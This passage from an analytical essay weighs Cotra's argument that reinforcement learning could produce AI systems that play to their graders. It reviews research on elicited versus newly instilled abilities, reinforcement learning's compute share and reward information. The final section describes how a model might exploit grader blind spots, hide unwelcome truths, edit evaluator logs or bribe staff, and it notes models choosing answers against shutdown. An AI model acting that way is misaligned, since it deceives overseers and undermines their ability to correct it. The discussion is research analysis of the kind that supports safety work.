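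Perez and colleagues' finding doesn't refute elicitation either. A base model can already give either answer to a two-option question, so the change requires no new ability. If a base model picks the answer against shutdown 30% of the time, and that answer earns 1 point more than the other, the penalty formula with $\beta$ at 0.5 raises the figure to 76%. But probably nobody set out to reward a wish to survive. People rewarded helpful answers, and the wish emerged as a side effect. The model may have inferred that a character who wants to help would want to go on helping, or it may have based its idea of an AI assistant on the many stories in which such assistants resist being switched off. The questionnaire can't distinguish these explanations.

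Which view is right may not matter for Cotra's argument. The later premises need a system that regularly behaves in ways the base model seldom did, but the behaviour doesn't have to be new. The evidence from 2022 counts against premise 2 for abilities but supports it for tendencies, because a modest amount of feedback had visibly changed how models presented themselves, partly in ways nobody had chosen.

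### A thousand examples, then three

*LIMA* (2023) strengthened the case that, in ordinary conversation, later training brings out abilities a model already has from pretraining. Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. In 43% of cases, people judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's, and in 65%, at least as good as those of an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. The researchers proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style to use with users.

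In December of that year, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, by Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues, compared each token in a chat model's answers with what the corresponding base model would have chosen given the same preceding text. For one pair of models, the two agreed on the most likely token about 78% of the time, and the chat model's choice was among the base model's top three about 92% of the time. The differences were mostly stylistic, such as greetings, linking words and warnings. With three fixed examples and some general instructions in the prompt, base models did about as well as chat models trained with fine-tuning or human feedback.

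Counting tokens can understate a change, because some tokens matter much more than others. Whether an answer helps with a burglary or declines to may depend on its first word, and after that the two models will agree on nearly every token. Both studies also measured the quality of chat answers, and the web contains many pleasant, well-informed answers of that kind. The studies predate models trained to reason at length, for which the web has fewer examples to imitate.

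### Many attempts at hard problems

From late 2024, developers increasingly used reinforcement learning to teach models to solve mathematics and coding problems by writing out long chains of reasoning, with a program checking the result. These models did far better than their predecessors on a single attempt. Many people assumed that the models had discovered new ways to reason, as game-playing systems had discovered new moves.

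Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this assumption with the sampling test, in a form known as pass@k. A problem counts as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. To estimate this reliably, the researchers generate $n$ answers to each problem, count the number $c$ that are correct, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

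The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters, was trained on 2,000 competition-style problems.

| Steps of reinforcement learning | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
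| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement made the model about four times as likely to solve a training problem at the first attempt, but the share it could solve in 256 attempts fell slightly. Yue and colleagues found similar patterns with larger models, other training algorithms, code, and problems with pictures. In a 30-question contest, a base model solved 23 questions with enough attempts, while its reinforced counterpart solved 19, all among those 23.

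The base model could have guessed some answers, since they are often just numbers, so the researchers read the reasoning behind its rare correct answers to the hardest problems. It had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of 25 grade-school problems that it seldom got right. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for correct code, which has to pass a whole set of tests.

They also measured how likely the base model was to write the reinforced model's answers, and found that these looked like texts the base model already tended to produce. That check covered only two problems, with 16 answers from each model, so it adds little to the evidence from the counts.

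Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it already had. But reweighting alone can't explain the decline in coverage. If correct answers score 1 and wrong answers 0, the penalty formula makes success more likely on every problem the base model ever solves, so the number of solvable problems should never fall. Yet it fell even on the problems used for training. A plausible reason is that the same network has to handle every problem, so strengthening an approach that works on most of them weakens another that works on a few. In their tests, adding a small penalty left the model's success on one attempt about the same but made it much worse on 128 attempts.

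A high score on 256 attempts means that someone with a reliable checker could get the right answer out of the base model by brute force. Someone without a checker would have 256 answers and no idea which to trust, so for them the reinforced model has an ability that the base model lacked. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to look for the limits of a model's reasoning, not to measure its usefulness.

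Training by imitation did extend those limits. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, a much larger model, clearly beat its base model at every number of attempts. So imitation can instill abilities too, though R1, like DeepSeek's specialists, had itself learned by reinforcement.

### Longer training

Yue and colleagues had tested fairly short training runs and left open whether longer ones would do better. A month later, in *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues, mostly at Nvidia, argued that they do. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. They penalised the model for moving away from a reference model, but periodically replaced the reference with the current version so that the model could move further. They reported that the trained model solved some kinds of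 problem that the starting model failed on no matter how many times it tried, and that it gained most where the starting model had been weakest.

Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on *ProRL*, later repeated the sampling test on its models with more attempts per question, up to 16,384. They counted a question as solved if a model got it right at least once. Of about 3,400 questions, the later version of ProRL solved 48 that its starting model had not, and failed on 175 that its starting model had solved.

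Some of those changes must be due to chance, since a model that succeeds once in ten thousand attempts may or may not succeed in a given sample. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and losses were more than three times as common.

The individual puzzles show three different patterns. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL succeeded on 96% of questions at the first attempt and the starting model on 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts, so the large first-attempt gain came from elicitation. In a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL was ahead by 28% to 4% with one attempt but behind by 30% to 40% with 1,024. On three other tasks, ProRL stayed ahead even at the largest number of attempts tested, so the training did instil something new there, as far as this test can show.

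The comparison applies imperfectly to premise 2 because ProRL started from a model that had already learned to imitate R1, not from an ordinary base model. That model had therefore inherited some of the results of R1's reinforcement learning. Measured from the true base model, the gains from reinforcement would probably look larger, though some of them would have come from imitation.

These studies also provide little evidence about the most capable systems. Their reinforced models have at most 32 billion parameters, and the problems usually require a single answer and no interaction. Yue and colleagues suggest that training over many rounds with a real environment might lead models to strategies they don't find now. Such training would be much closer to what Cotra described than training on contest problems is.

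### Skills in combination

However long training lasts, reinforcement might stay close to what a model can already do, because the model has nothing to learn from when all its attempts at a problem fail. In the method that Yue and colleagues mostly used, the model makes eight attempts at a problem, and training strengthens those that scored above the group's average. When all eight fail, they score the same, so training strengthens none of them. For a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts, this happens more than 99% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) calls this a trap, since the problems that most require new reasoning provide no reward to learn from, and argues that training needs some outside structure to get past it.

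A common way around this is to start with problems the model can sometimes solve and gradually make them harder. How well this works depends largely on whether the model can combine skills it learned separately.

*OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, used reinforcement learning to train models on two skills separately. The models were often right more than 69% of the time on each skill, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required both. On problems that called for a new strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. However, the training included no combined problems. Lifan Yuan and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), did train on combinations, in an artificial task where they controlled which basic operations the model knew. They reported that the model learned to combine operations through reinforcement, and could then handle longer chains than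 it had trained on.

If researchers teach a model certain skills themselves and then reinforce it, they know much more precisely what was there before. This makes for a better test than sampling from a model whose pretraining nobody fully knows. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and an arithmetic of only 11 numbers. They shuffled the numbers' names for each problem so that the model couldn't rely on ordinary sums. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of steps, and asked for the result. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number.

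The researchers taught some copies of the model to work forwards through the steps, some to work backwards from the end, and some to do either. Working forwards is the natural method for the first type of problem, and working backwards for the second. They taught these methods on problems with two to five steps, then used reinforcement learning on problems of either the same length or six to nine steps. The table gives each copy's accuracy on the longer problems.

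| Methods taught beforehand | Before reinforcement | After reinforcement on short problems | After reinforcement on long problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

Copies that knew both methods had been choosing between them at random. Reinforcement quickly taught them to match the method to the problem, which explains most of their improvement. Copies that knew only one method got better at it, sometimes by a lot. On long problems that suited it, the backwards method went from 39% to 96%. But none of these copies discovered the other method, although it would have earned them more reward.

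Krishnamurthy and colleagues then tried chains of three to five linked problems. Reinforcement extended the skill to these longer chains if the earlier training had included chains of two, but it brought no improvement if that training had included only single problems, even though the model could do every part. The researchers acknowledge that this result seems to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' finding. The size of the first step may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues started training with pairs, which a model might occasionally get right by accident. A model that has never linked two problems and starts with three may never earn a reward.

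The line between eliciting and instilling therefore depends on the order in which a developer presents the tasks. If each task is just within reach of a model that has learned the previous one, every stage is elicitation relative to the stage before, but the last stage can still be far beyond anything the base model would have produced. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports training on combined tasks for a different reason. It found that such training also improves the separate skills, while practising those skills separately does less for combinations. It therefore recommends concentrating on checkable tasks with many dependent steps, such as an agent using several tools in the right order. Cotra had assumed that Magma's curriculum would consist of much the same kind of task.

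## What the small compute share of reinforcement learning shows

A simpler objection to premise 2, the claim that reinforcement learning changes a model substantially, is based only on the amount of training. In 2022, nearly all the compute used to train a language model went into pretraining, so it would be surprising if the last percent or two turned a predictor into something with goals.

### The figures for InstructGPT

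Ouyang and colleagues give their figures in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does $10^{15}$ operations a second for a whole day, or about $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Training it on the contractors' demonstrations took 4.9, and the reinforcement stage took 60. As shares of pretraining, these come to

$$\frac{60}{3640} \approx 1.6\%, \qquad \frac{60 + 4.9}{3640} \approx 1.8\%,$$

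which agrees with the "less than 2%" that OpenAI announced.

Even 1.6% overstates reinforcement's share. OpenAI mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into that stage to keep the model from getting worse at other tasks, and part of the stage's compute went to predicting this text. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a review of ways to improve finished models with little compute, gives lower estimates: about 0.1% for training on demonstrations and 0.2% for the training that used human comparisons. The mixed-in text may explain some of the difference.

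OpenAI used its figure only to argue that the training had added few new capabilities. Extending this to goals takes a further inference, which OpenAI did not make but which its figures invite:

1. Reinforcement learning uses very little compute compared with pretraining.
2. Training that uses little compute changes a model only a little.
3. A model that has changed only a little is still a predictor, with no goals of its own.

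The first step was true of InstructGPT. The other two were doubtful even then.

### Small amounts of training with large effects

InstructGPT is a counterexample to the second step, at least for behaviour, since people preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 model a hundred times larger. Its abilities changed much less. According to the 2023 review, it scored little or no better than GPT-3 on standard language tests.

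Training that uses little compute can also improve abilities. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) describes training Google's PaLM further on a different prediction objective, without any reward, using a thousandth of the original compute. The new version substantially outperformed the old one at both 8 billion and 540 billion parameters. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, rewarding models for correct reasoning similarly offered, for a time, gains comparable to those from larger pretraining runs at a tiny fraction of the cost.

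The effect also depends on how a developer spends the compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on mathematics problems and tracked the share of new problems they got right. They fitted the curve

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $R_0$ is the share right before reinforcement, $R_C$ the share after spending compute $C$, and $A$ the ceiling that the method approaches. At $C_{\text{mid}}$ the model has made half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

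If $B$ is 1, using ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ gives 91% of the possible gain, and using a hundred times gives 99%, so most of the gain can come early, with relatively little compute. The ceiling also varies between methods, so no one could predict it from the amount of compute alone. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 just by doing the arithmetic in the model's final layer more precisely.

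### How much a reward can tell a model

The objection is stronger if we compare information instead of compute. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this comparison in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He measures information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

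In pretraining, the model receives the correct next token after each prediction. GPT-3's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so each token could in principle provide about 16 bits of information. But a model already trained on a lot of text can predict most text fairly well, so each token provides less new information. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per episode, however long the episode lasts. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the result carries on average

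$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 when it succeeds one time in ten, and about 0.01 when it succeeds one time in a thousand. An attempt at a hard mathematics problem can run to more than 10,000 tokens, which works out at less than 0.0001 bits per token. For long jobs on a computer, Ord guesses at a million tokens per attempt, and then the reward carries less than a millionth of a bit per token.

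These are upper limits, and a model may learn less from either kind of training. Ord also notes that partial credit could carry more than one bit, and that some bits are worth much more than others. For example, knowing whether a program works is usually more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

Reinforcement learning for InstructGPT used 1.6% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining, but by a rough estimate, the human judgments behind it held less than a millionth as much information as the pretraining text. Contractors ranked at most nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so each ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, and all of them together carry at most about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes. GPT-3 was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, which at 3 bits each is 900 billion bits, or more than 100 gigabytes.

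This is a good reason to doubt that feedback taught InstructGPT much about the world. Nobody could learn French from 76 kilobytes of rankings. But choosing between abilities a model already has takes far less information than learning them. If a base model can write both English and French, a single bit can specify which one to use, and that choice changes every word of the answer.

More generally, selecting a behaviour that the base model shows with probability $q$ takes about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. Selecting the full repair of the averaging function, which the base model wrote one time in a thousand, takes about 10 bits. A behaviour that appears once in a trillion attempts would take only about 40 bits, if it ever came up in training.

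Feedback on one prompt also changes a model's answers to others, as InstructGPT's answers to French prompts showed. If every prompt instead needed its own 10 bits of feedback, InstructGPT's rankings would have been enough for about 61,000 prompts.

This weakens the third step of the objection. On the simulator view, a base model can already write characters who pursue goals, so further training might need very little information to make one of them permanent. A goal like getting the highest possible score also takes little information to specify if the model has already learned what scores are. The calculation shows only that a shortage of information wouldn't prevent reinforcement learning from producing such a goal, not that it does produce one. A shortage would be a bigger obstacle to a goal that relied on ideas or skills the model hadn't learned in pretraining.

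Ord suspects that reinforcement learning makes up for providing little information by focusing on a narrow set of tasks. It can take a model very far on the tasks a developer chooses, as it did with Go, without improving much else. Pretraining improved models more broadly, and the public kept finding abilities in GPT-3 and GPT-4 that the developers hadn't known about. Ord expects fewer such surprises as reinforcement learning takes up more of training. If he is right, Magma would need a very wide curriculum to make Alex a general researcher, or would need to get most of that breadth from pretraining.

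### How many parameters change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured the change directly in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, by comparing the parameters of ten published models before and after reinforcement learning. They counted several methods as reinforcement learning, including some that learn from stored pairs of better and worse answers. This training left between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning straight from a base model, 86% were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps. Training on demonstrations left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

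This supports the objection less than it first seems to. In a model the size of GPT-3, 14% of the parameters would be about 25 billion, and the changes reached nearly every layer. The changes also had almost the highest possible rank, so they could adjust the signals passing through a layer in nearly every direction.

Mukherjee and colleagues then returned to the starting model, froze every parameter that reinforcement learning had not changed, and repeated the training on the rest. They did this with two training methods, and both times the result was almost identical to the original trained model and scored at least as well on the tests. Changing a minority of the parameters was therefore enough to produce the whole improvement.

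The changes seem to have been small because the models were training on text much like their own. When a model trained on its own correct answers, without a reinforcement algorithm, 91% of its parameters stayed the same, compared with only about 7% when models learned from stored preferences between answers unlike their own. Removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model made hardly any difference. These results fit the view that reinforcement mostly makes some of a model's existing answers more likely, which requires changing fewer parameters than teaching it to imitate someone else.

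Some parameters that seemed unchanged had probably moved a little. Developers commonly store parameters in the bfloat16 format, which keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a parameter's size disappears in rounding. If training moves a parameter from 0.5 to 0.501, the computer still stores 0.5.

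In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with a test designed for this format. They found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of parameters unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% for training on demonstrations. Making each training step larger, so that more of the changes survived rounding, removed most of the difference from a model in which every parameter had changed.

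The two lowest figures for reinforcement, 38% and 36%, were for the two versions of ProRL, the model that Nvidia researchers trained for an unusually long time. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also found that more parameters change as reinforcement goes on. So the claim that reinforcement leaves most of a model unchanged depends partly on training runs being short.

There is better support for a weaker version of the claim, that something of the predictor survives reinforcement. The best evidence from inside the models comes from Zhu and colleagues, who compared five models that had started from the same parameters and trained on different data. The visible changes fell in the same places more often than chance would predict, so pretraining seems to influence where reinforcement makes its changes. Reinforcement also disturbed the strongest patterns in the pretrained parameters less than training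 on demonstrations did.

It is still unclear how much can be inferred about goals from that. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 report, co-written by John Schulman, which found that reinforcement learning can work about as well when the change to each block of parameters is limited to a matrix of rank 1. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, this means learning 8,192 numbers instead of about 17 million, or 0.05% as many. Ordinary reinforcement learning may therefore spread its changes more widely than necessary.

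Large changes to a model's parameters don't prove much either. Training on demonstrations alters most of them, and few people would take that as a sign that the model has acquired goals. We can't tell from the number of altered parameters whether a model has learned a new writing style or a new aim.

### How the share has moved

The first step of the objection, that reinforcement uses very little compute, looked at least as true at the end of 2024 as it had in 2022. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining (a GPU-hour is one processor running for one hour). The next stage extended the length of text the model could handle, and all the training after that took 5,000 GPU-hours, or 0.2% of the pretraining figure. But DeepSeek also taught V3 to reason by having it imitate models from its R1 series, and the 5,000 hours can't include R1's own training.

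Khatri and colleagues report that R1-Zero, which started from the V3 base model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. This was 3.75% of the pretraining compute, about 20 times the share that DeepSeek reported for V3.

Reinforcement takes up a larger share of GPU-hours than of operations, because the model spends much of its time generating text, which uses processors less efficiently than pretraining does. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, assumes that processors reach 15% to 35% of their top speed in pretraining and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, R1-Zero's share falls to about 1.9% of operations, slightly more than InstructGPT's 1.6%. R1-Zero was much better at reasoning than its base model, so the comparison is more evidence that the amount of compute used for reinforcement is a poor guide to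 its effect.

OpenAI and xAI went further in 2025. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement compute for its reasoning model o3 as for its predecessor o1, and that xAI made a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. These figures measure growth, and the starting share for o1 isn't public. If reinforcement was 1% of pretraining compute for o1, a tenfold increase on the same base model would make it 10% for o3. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis claims that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all used the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, OpenAI's progress over about 18 months came entirely from what it did after pretraining.

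The highest figure comes from a weak source, a marketing agency's blog post. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) says that the coding company Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its model Composer 1.5 than went into pretraining the base model. The post also says that this is now normal at frontier laboratories, but one coding model isn't enough evidence for that.

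| Model | What the figure compares with pretraining | Share |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Reinforcement stage, in operations | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Later training other than the long-text stage, in GPU-hours | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning, in GPU-hours | 3.75% |
| Composer 1.5, second-hand | Reinforcement learning, in compute | Over 100% |

The rows don't measure quite the same thing, and none of them includes failed experiments, which can matter a good deal. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a model whose developers published their full training process, says that pretraining took most of the GPU-hours but that later training took "a non-trivial share". The developers ran each later stage several times to find good settings. For the stage that trains on demonstrations, which is not reinforcement learning, they tried four settings on 256 processors each for 36 hours,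 or about 37,000 GPU-hours. They put the cost of the model at $2.75 million, which buys about 1.4 million GPU-hours at their price of $2 an hour, so this one search came to nearly 3% of that.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear not to have published reinforcement learning's share of compute for any of their 2026 models. Outsiders therefore cannot check the first step of the argument for the systems that matter most to it.

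Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning's share of compute will keep growing. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates from OpenAI's published results that a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute gives the same improvement as a 100-fold increase in the compute a model uses to answer. He thinks the large increases so far were possible only because developers started from a very low base, and that such increases will soon become impractical. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data behind this.

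*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) comes closer to showing what developers should do. It fits a formula to a set of training runs and uses it to compare 400 ways of dividing each budget between pretraining and reinforcement. The best share for reinforcement rises with the total budget, but this is an extrapolation, since nobody trained most of the models it compares. The study also found that reinforcement did more for success on a single attempt, while success over many attempts depended more on the scale of pretraining, much as Yue and colleagues' sampling tests would suggest.

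### If reinforcement took as much compute as pretraining

Cotra's forecast did not depend on reinforcement learning's share of training compute in 2022. Alex trains on far more tasks than InstructGPT did, and they are much harder. At most, one could conclude from InstructGPT's 1.6% share that the models of the time were poor evidence for premise 2. Even that objection is now much weaker, because developers have since increased the amount of reinforcement learning tenfold or more from one model to the next, and they no longer publish the figures needed to show that its share is still small.

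The version of the argument based on information doesn't depend on the share of compute. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on $10^{13}$ tokens, roughly Ord's figure for GPT-4, and then has it write the same number of tokens in reinforcement learning, at 10,000 per attempt. The model makes a billion attempts and receives at most a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. At 3 bits per token, pretraining supplied 30,000 times as much. Nearly everything the model knew about the world would still come from pretraining, which is a good reason to expect reinforcement learning to keep relying heavily on what the model learned there.

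The small compute share is a much weaker reason to expect that the model will keep behaving like a predictor. A billion bits is about 1,600 times the most information InstructGPT's rankings could have contained, and those rankings were enough to change how the model responded to most requests.

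## Whether training for reward produces a system that plays to its graders

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior scores well, and the people and programs that give the scores make mistakes. Under Premise 3, a capable model will learn to exploit those mistakes knowingly, which Cotra calls playing the training game. Plenty of evidence now shows that models exploit scoring flaws, but it is much harder to show that they do so by reasoning about the grader.

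### From graders' mistakes to the training game

The argument has four steps:

1. Graders make predictable mistakes, so some dishonest or harmful actions score better than honest ones.
2. A model that understands its own situation well enough can predict those mistakes.
3. A model that uses them earns more reward on average than one that is always honest and obedient.
4. Training favours whatever earns more reward, so it pushes the model towards using them.

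The simplest kind of mistake graders make is a false belief. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the sun, it would get more reward for hiding or softening this than for saying so. Cotra would find it very surprising if Magma's engineers had no comparable blind spots. Other mistakes come from inattention, since people tend to undervalue rare disasters and harms spread thinly over many victims. Alex could therefore raise its score by making Magma's supply chain cheaper from day to day but less able to survive a severe shortage, because the savings would show up at once while the shortage might be years away.

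This step is hard to dispute when humans do the grading, but it is less certain for the automatic checks that developers now rely on. If a check has no flaws, a system can pass it only by doing honest work. But software tests have flaws, and a model that grades essays against a rubric may have biases that another model can learn.

The *Appendices* to Cotra's post describe cruder tricks that Alex might try, such as editing the logs its evaluators read, changing the web page where they enter scores, or bribing an employee. Cotra considers these more speculative because people would see them as blatant violations and punish Alex if they found out. She also expects developers to retroactively correct rewards when they learn more about what a model did. The final recorded reward would then be the one that matters, so Alex would have reason to avoid only the tricks that somebody might later uncover.

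### How much the model knows about its own position

Step 2 depends on *situational awareness*. Cotra uses the term for a cluster of skills, such as a system's ability to make predictions about itself as distinct from the rest of the world, and to understand who has power over it and how its actions affect them. A system can have more or less of it. Computer-controlled video game characters show none. GPT-3, given the right prompt, would say that it was a language model trained by OpenAI, but it couldn't consistently predict text about its own design and training. A dog that waits until nobody is looking before it steals food shows more awareness than GPT-3 in one respect, since it understands what its owner will punish.

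Cotra expected Alex to be far beyond any of these. She compared Alex to a student who knows how a professor's politics affect essay grades, or to a junior lawyer who knows that drinking with colleagues after work affects who makes partner.

Her reason is that Magma could hardly avoid teaching Alex these things. Much of Alex's reward comes from people, so it can learn from their ratings what they like and what they fail to notice. Evaluators would probably tell Alex outright that it is a model in training, because knowing this makes it a better assistant. Magma also wants Alex to automate machine-learning research, which requires understanding reward signals and the software that human raters use. Cotra thinks censoring all this would remove much of Alex's economic value.

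This step depends least of the four on how reinforcement learning works, because a model can learn most of what it needs from text. But a model might be able to please a grader and still seldom do so. The disagreement is mostly about whether training would make Alex do it.

### Twenty episodes in a thousand

Suppose Alex trains on 1,000 episodes. In 980 of them, an honest policy and a policy of pleasing the grader do equally well. In the other 20, the grader is mistaken, and the policy of pleasing the grader gets more reward.

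| Policy | Score in 980 episodes | Score in 20 episodes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.984 |
| Grader-pleasing | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Cotra argues that a few such situations are enough, because the best overall strategy is then to play along and watch for the next one. If Magma removed all 20, the two policies would do equally well, and it would be unclear which one training would produce.

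The averages show which policy is better, but not whether training would find it. That depends partly on how often the model already tries to please the grader. Let $p$ be the probability that it does so in one of the 20 episodes. Its average reward is

$$J(p) = 0.98 + 0.02\,(0.2 + 0.7p) = 0.984 + 0.014p.$$

If a single adjustable number $\theta$ controls this probability, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the pull that training exerts on it is

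$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = 0.014\,p(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.5$ the pull is 0.0035. At $p = 0.001$, when the model pleases the grader at one opportunity in a thousand, the pull is about 250 times weaker. Such a model will please the grader only about once in 50,000 episodes, and the reward can't strengthen this behavior until it occurs.

Once it happens, though, the advantage is easy to detect. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task, and within one of the 20 episodes the difference is 0.7, compared with an average of 0.014. A cruder method that compared the two policies' average scores would also detect it eventually. If scores varied from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 0.3, the gap would be twice its standard error after about 3,700 episodes with each policy, which is not many in a large training run.

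A penalty for moving away from the starting model can also limit this behaviour. Under the penalty formula, complete training would multiply the odds of pleasing the grader rather than answering honestly by $e^{0.7/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If those odds start at one in a thousand, the model would please the grader about 3% of the time with $\beta$ at 0.2 and 52% with $\beta$ at 0.1. A modest change in a setting that developers choose for other reasons could therefore determine whether the behaviour stays rare or becomes the usual response.

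How exploitable moments are spread across episodes also matters. A commenter on Cotra's post argued that the pressure would be weak because a model would already have reliable ways of doing what people want by the time it became aware of its situation. She replied that in basically every complex episode, a model could do slightly better by thinking about the reward and being a little less than forthright. Suppose honesty lowered the reward by 0.01 in every episode. The average gap would be about the same as in the table, but Alex would encounter it in every episode instead of 20 in a thousand, so training would be much more likely to find it.

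The commenter found this convincing, but wondered whether reward-seeking would take over or just be added to the model's existing habits. The example can't settle that, because a model could score 0.998 either by working out in every episode what the grader wants, or by being honest on most subjects and having learned to agree with people about politics without ever thinking about grades.

### Turner's objection

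In July 2022, the month of Cotra's post, the alignment researcher Alex Turner published *Reward is not the optimization target*. He defined a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He argued that reinforcement learning would probably not produce such agents.

Turner's main point is that reward is a signal that changes a model by strengthening the computations that led to the rewarded action, rather than something the model receives and enjoys. He imagines a person pressing a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot is presumably processing information about trash as it works, so the button strengthens habits of recognising trash and picking it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, nothing has yet strengthened a tendency to seek it. If the robot by then aims to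 put trash away, it even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead.

Turner rejects the argument that training should produce systems that pursue reward because it selects for high reward. By the same reasoning, people's overriding aim should be to leave descendants, since evolution selected them for that, but few people treat it as such. Selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with it. If the robot's target is always the only red object in the room, training supports seeking red objects as much as seeking reward.

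That answer works for the 980 episodes in the example where doing the task earns the reward, but much less well for the 20 where the two diverge. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made a similar point in the comments on Turner's essay. He expects that a model with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to perform better in training by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. He therefore expects gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters, to usually favour choosing actions for their expected reward. Lukas Finnveden, also commenting, thought that a model might well learn to value the task if it could get undeserved reward only by seizing control of the reward system. He found this less plausible if reward and task always differed slightly, as they do with human feedback.

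Steve Byrnes, who also took part in the discussion, agreed with Finnveden about the direction of the pressure but did not think it had to decide the outcome. Training usually includes other influences, such as penalties that favour certain kinds of solution, and these can outweigh a slightly higher reward.

In the comments under Cotra's post, Turner asked why she thought a model would come to value reward for its own sake. She answered that she was agnostic about that. She was claiming that working out how to get the most reward would win out over always doing the nice thing, and that models with many different motives could adopt this reward-seeking strategy. Turner asked where the pressure would come from, since designers would hardly throw away an impressive system for missing one reward. Cotra answered that it would come from gradient descent, not the designers. Turner also pointed out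 that some neuroscientists know that stimulating the brain's reward system is highly rewarding, yet they don't wire themselves up to do it.

Cotra's and Turner's positions are closer than they look. A model that flatters its graders because it wants to be deployed or to seem competent plays Cotra's training game without being a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Turner's objection still bears on the last step of Cotra's argument, because reward can strengthen a model's habit of considering what the grader wants only after the model has started to consider it.

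Pretraining makes this obstacle smaller, because a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward. Turner's robot, by contrast, learns about trash long before it learns about reward. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not yet analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then, partly because of pretraining, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

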